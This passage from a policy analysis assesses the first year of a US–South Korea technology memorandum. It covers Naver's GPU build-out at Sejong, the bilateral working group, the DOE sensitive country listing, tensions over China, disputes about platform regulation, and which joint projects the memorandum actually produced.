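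The building schedules alone make it unlikely that the companies could have installed most of their GPUs by November, though officials did not blame power or space for any late deliveries in their statements that month. SK's Ulsan centre was due in 2027. Naver planned to start up the first 55 megawatts at Sejong in the first half of 2027, according to Financial News (2026). By the same rough calculation, that stage has room for about 27,500 GPUs, less than half of Naver's 60,000, so Naver would have to put the rest elsewhere or wait for the site to expand.

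### The expansion at Sejong

Naver and Nvidia first announced the 55-megawatt stage in June 2026. On 25 July Nvidia (2026) said the two companies and the asset manager Brookfield planned to expand the site to 200 megawatts by 2028. The figure of "roughly 100,000 GPUs" comes from Nvidia's blog, where the company also said they would be Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell.

The expansion has a clearer budget than the 2025 plan. Financial News put the total at $10 billion, of which Brookfield would arrange up to $9 billion and Nvidia would invest $1 billion in Naver. Nam reported that Nvidia paid its part on 6 November and received 4.13 per cent of Naver's shares. Nvidia is thus helping to finance Naver's purchases as well as supplying its chips. *Naver taps Brookfield for up to US$9 billion in data center financing* (Wang, 2026) reported that Naver was considering having a Brookfield-led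 investment vehicle own the GPUs while a Naver subsidiary sold the computing capacity.

It is unclear whether these 100,000 GPUs are additional to the 260,000. Nvidia compared the expansion only with the June plan and did not mention the 60,000 GPUs promised to Naver in 2025. Those were to be Blackwell chips, which suggests a separate purchase. But Naver could have switched its order to the newer model, and Bae was still using the total of 260,000 in November, well after the expansion was public. The total planned for the five buyers rises to 300,000 if the Sejong chips replace Naver's original 60,000, or to 360,000 if they are all additional.

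## Korean reactions, and what had been done by late 2026

On the day the memorandum was signed, South Korea's science ministry said it hoped the agreement would help expand the two countries' scientific partnership into a "technological alliance" covering basic research, strategic technologies and research security, according to Asia Business Daily. In South Korea, "the alliance" normally means the defence alliance with the United States, so the ministry was setting a high standard. Thirteen months later, the two governments had a working group and met often, but they do not appear to have announced a joint project resulting from the memorandum.

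### The working group and the Joint Committee

The first formal step came almost four months after the signing. On 19 February 2026 Bae and Kratsios, both in New Delhi for international meetings on AI, agreed to set up a working group to carry out the memorandum. The Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Korea-U.S. Technology Prosperity MOU Implementation Working Group* (2026) reported that the group would consist of officials and experts, have subcommittees for particular technologies, and announce its results at the 12th meeting of the Joint Committee in the second half of the year. Bae said the two countries were now "embarking on deriving practical cooperation", which suggests that the memorandum had not produced much by then.

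South Korea's science ministry and the US State Department coordinate the group for their respective countries, according to DigitalToday (2026). This partly settles who in Washington, other than OSTP, would look after the memorandum. But the State Department had closed its science cooperation office the year before, so it may have few people to do the work.

Four days after the New Delhi meeting, vice science minister Ryu Je-myung met Michael Needham, a State Department adviser, in Seoul. DigitalToday reported that Ryu asked for Needham's support for the working group and for American cooperation in holding the Joint Committee that year. The request suggests that Seoul was not certain the committee would meet. The two also discussed how to carry out parts of the Joint Fact Sheet, so some of the same officials deal with both the fact sheet and the technology deal.

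By 9 April the working group had held its first meeting, which dealt mostly with its structure, final goals and priorities. MLex's *South Korea, US launch working group to implement technology-prosperity deal* (2026) listed the planned fields as AI, digital infrastructure, biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, quantum technology, basic and advanced research, research security, and space. These fields cover nearly everything in the memorandum, so the two sides had not yet narrowed its scope. "Digital infrastructure" seems to have replaced the February plan's "telecommunications" with a broader term that could also cover data centres.

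The later meetings were less specific. In August Koo Hyuk-chae, another vice science minister, met the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, in Washington to discuss the group's progress, but The Korea Times reported no results. On 1 September Bae met Kratsios in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, at a US-hosted meeting of innovation ministers from the G20 group of large economies. *배경훈 부총리, G20 혁신 장관회의 참석…AI·과학기술 협력 논의* (안, 2026) reports that the two discussed AI and other technology issues but does not mention the memorandum.

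Bae and Kratsios met again in Kyoto in early October, at an annual forum on science and society. 정 (2026) reported in *배경훈 "과학기술 정책, 대전환 필요한 시점"* that this time they discussed follow-up to the memorandum. They also joined representatives of about ten other countries in the "Kyoto Vision", an OSTP-led statement on research funding, the use of AI in science and the training of scientists. Countries evidently did not need a working deal to be included, since Britain took part although Washington had suspended its Technology Prosperity Deal, and so did Germany, which has none.

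It is hard to credit the memorandum with the three meetings between Bae and Kratsios, because all of them took place at events that both had other reasons to attend. The memorandum may well have made it easier for them to talk, though, and regular contact helps when a project gets stuck.

The Joint Committee does not appear to have met by early December 2026. Its 11th meeting was in Seoul in May 2023, more than three and a half years earlier, according to the White House's *Readout of U.S.-ROK Joint Committee Meeting* (2023). The agenda then already included AI, nuclear physics and biotechnology. The committee could still meet before the end of the year, but a delay into 2027 looks more likely.

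It is too early to call the memorandum a failure. Cole Donovan, the former OSTP official, warned at the outset that tangible results could take years, and it is normal for a working group to spend its first months on organisation. The ministry's use of the word "alliance" is harder to defend, because an alliance would need projects with budgets and assigned staff, and the working group has yet to present any in public.

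### Still on the sensitive country list?

On the day of the signing, Asia Business Daily also suggested that the memorandum had eased much of South Korea's concern about the US Department of Energy's sensitive country list. South Korea is probably still on that list, because there is no reliable report of its removal and Seoul would have had good reason to publicise it.

The government had been trying to reverse the listing since before it took effect. In late March 2025, Ahn Duk-geun, then industry minister, met Energy Secretary Chris Wright in Washington, and they agreed to start working-level talks to resolve the issue quickly. The Korea Times (2025) reported the agreement but predicted a long wait. The Energy Department had first listed South Korea in the early 1980s and did not remove it until 1994.

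The listing requires Korean researchers to get approval 45 days in advance, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Is the US Sensitive Country Activation a Warning*. This is a nuisance for an exchange planned a year ahead, but a researcher invited to join an experiment at short notice could miss it.

How much the memorandum can help depends on why the department listed South Korea, which remains unclear. The South Korean foreign ministry blamed security problems involving the department's laboratories. If it was right, the working group's planned subcommittee on research security is a sensible remedy, because South Korea could use it to show that its universities and institutes have improved their checks. But some analysts in Seoul connected the listing with growing calls for South Korea to acquire its own nuclear weapons, which better checks on visiting scholars would not address.

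An agreement in August 2026 probably matters more to Korean physicists than the memorandum, because the Department of Energy itself signed it. During the same trip to Washington, Koo signed a statement of interest in nuclear and high-energy physics with Dario Gil, the department's under secretary for science. The two sides will look for ways to cooperate on large research facilities and promote partnerships in computational science, which uses computer simulation to study problems that are hard to test by experiment. According to The Korea Times, a joint quantum committee will carry out the agreement, though this task is broader than the committee's name suggests.

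A statement of interest is a weak commitment, and The Korea Times did not report any change to the listing. Still, the department was willing to plan joint work with a country it had classed as sensitive, which suggests the listing is less of a barrier than South Koreans feared in 2025. Removal may also become less urgent for Washington, since the two sides can cooperate while South Korea remains on the list.

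It is unclear whether the memorandum led to this agreement. The memorandum covers basic research and participation in large projects, which fits the agreement's subject. But nuclear physics was on the Joint Committee's agenda two years before the memorandum, and the newspaper presents the talks with Klein about the working group as a separate item.

### Was it a move against China?

Asia Business Daily read the memorandum partly as a move against China and, in the same article, reported that Chinese Premier Li Qiang had appealed to South Korea and Japan for more scientific cooperation. He made the appeal at a summit of South-East Asian countries in Malaysia, shortly before the leaders gathered in Gyeongju.

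The appeal is weak evidence about the memorandum. Li spoke before the signing, and the newspaper does not report that Li mentioned the memorandum or the United States. China has many other reasons to want technology from South Korea and Japan.

The remarks by Ha and Bae in the same article do not mention China either, which is understandable given South Korea's trade with China. South Korean officials could support the export of "trusted" technology without naming any country as untrusted.

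South Korea's later choices are better evidence of where it stands. In October 2026 it hosted the Quantum Development Group, a US-led body of 13 countries that works on research security, supply chains and standards. The State Department wrote about the meeting that "who sets the rules matters," as quoted in The Korea Times' *US highlights quantum technology cooperation with S. Korea, other partners* (2026). In November second vice foreign minister Kim Jina attended the Pax Silica Retreat in San Francisco, part of a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains. Kim also signed a San Francisco declaration, according to The Korea Herald's *Senior S. Korean, US diplomats discuss AI cooperation, strategic investment* (2026).

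South Korea has joined several American-led groups that exclude China. The memorandum fits this pattern, and Washington saw it as part of its competition with China. But joining a group on standards or supply chains is a much smaller commitment than refusing to sell to Chinese customers, which the memorandum does not require South Korea to do.

### The dispute over platforms and data

South Korea's freedom to regulate American technology companies was the most contentious issue after the signing. The issue arose from the memorandum's clause on "operational burdens" and data hosting, but debate soon shifted to the firmer digital commitments in the Joint Fact Sheet.

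The fact sheet is a political document that no court could enforce, but it is already part of the evidence in a trade case. The White House's text is Exhibit 26 in a case before the US Trade Representative centred on Coupang, the American-listed online retailer. The case falls under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the office investigate another country's trade practices and respond with tariffs. The memorandum's milder wording, about trying to reduce burdens, would be much less useful to anyone bringing such a case.

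Section 301 has also become more important to Washington since the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency-powers tariffs in early 2026. Complaints about Korean practices gave the administration another possible basis for tariffs. The Korea Economic Institute's *Q1 2026 U.S.-Korea Trade, Investment, and Diplomacy Ledger* (2026) lists new Section 301 investigations targeting South Korea among the main events of the same quarter.

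By November 2026, American companies had obtained part of what they wanted. On the fact sheet's first anniversary, CCIA (2026), a trade association of communications and technology firms, welcomed South Korea's steps to allow exports of high-resolution map data. Google's request for such data was still under review a year earlier. CCIA also praised the introduction of attorney–client privilege in official investigations, which lets a company withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers from investigators.

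CCIA objected to limited access to the public sector's cloud market, to what it called discriminatory enforcement of competition law, and to network usage fees. It also argued that several draft laws, including a Platform Fairness Bill, went against the spirit of the fact sheet and would target American suppliers. CCIA speaks for companies that would gain from weaker rules, so its use of "discriminatory" is not neutral. A rule that applies to every large platform may affect American companies most because many of the largest platforms are American.

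The complaint about cloud computing is the closest to the memorandum's subject. If the memorandum's clause on data hosting had removed many barriers, the cloud market would have been an obvious place to see it, but a year later CCIA still described access to that market as an impediment.

The South Korean government has responded mainly by supporting the fact sheet as a whole. In September 2026 Foreign Minister Cho Hyun met Senator Bill Hagerty and Representatives Jim Jordan and Gregory Meeks in Washington and urged Congress to support its swift implementation, according to The Korea Times' *FM Cho meets US lawmakers to discuss alliance, regional security* (2026). Seoul has reason to support the whole fact sheet. American technology companies quote its digital commitments, but it also contains things Seoul wants Washington to deliver, such as lower tariffs and approval for nuclear-powered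 submarines.

In San Francisco, Kim took a similar approach to AI regulation, explaining the aims of South Korea's AI Basic Act in a meeting with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. The South Korean foreign ministry's account, as reported by The Korea Herald, does not mention an offer to change the law. The memorandum's term on AI policy frameworks was meant to encourage this kind of conversation, but this one took place between diplomats, apparently outside the working group.

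South Korea has so far made some concessions and is still considering platform laws that American companies oppose. Most of the pressure on its freedom to regulate comes from the threat of tariffs and would probably exist without the memorandum.

### Dependence on American technology

Under the export plan, South Korea also risks becoming a customer for the American AI stack instead of a partner in selling it. Its officials are clearly aware of this. Kim stressed to Helberg that South Korea had broad capabilities across the AI value chain, from chips to applications. The government is also backing three large projects of its own, in semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI.

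South Korea is strong in the first of these, at least in memory chips. The other two depend heavily on Nvidia's processors, but through commercial orders that the memorandum did not create. The memorandum would add to this dependence if the two countries began exporting joint packages built around American chips. No such export deal appears to have followed yet.

American companies also have their own access to South Korean policymakers. On 25 November 2026 the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea met Ha, by then vice chair of the presidential council on AI strategy. *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation* (Lee, 2026) reported that they discussed infrastructure, semiconductors, models, software, safety and international standards. The chamber said its AI council would keep working with the government on policies to support investment. The subjects discussed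 at the meeting overlap heavily with the memorandum's, and companies can raise them without waiting for the working group.

### Which projects came from the memorandum?

The memorandum covers so many fields that almost any scientific agreement between the two countries can look like a result of it. Some of this cooperation predates the signing. NASA had announced the Korean satellite for Artemis II months earlier. The United States launched the Quantum Development Group in July 2024, and the group's October 2026 meeting in South Korea was its sixth.

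It is harder to tell whether the deal led to the agreement to send a Korean radiation detector to the Moon. On 14 August 2026 the Korea AeroSpace Administration signed an agreement with NASA to carry the detector on a private American lander, Money Today's *Korean Radiation Detector to Be Mounted on U.S. Private Lunar Lander* reported. Intuitive Machines will build the lander under Commercial Lunar Payload Services, a NASA programme named in the memorandum. The detector will measure cosmic radiation and neutrons at the Moon's south pole to help researchers assess the danger to astronauts and equipment. South Korea plans to finish the flight model in 2027, and NASA plans to launch it in 2030, though the date may change.

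Most of the evidence suggests that the memorandum did not lead to this agreement, although the agreement came less than ten months after the signing and in a field that the memorandum covers. The two space agencies made the agreement, while OSTP and the science ministry signed the memorandum. Money Today's report does not mention the memorandum. The detector already had its place on the lander by April 2026, when the working group held its first meeting. Because the detector is due for completion in 2027, it was probably in development well before October 2025.

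The memorandum may still have helped, for example by showing NASA that the White House approved of Korean instruments on American landers. Such help is hard to detect from outside, and the project would probably have gone ahead anyway. Of the two countries' joint work in the first year, only the working group clearly resulted from the memorandum.
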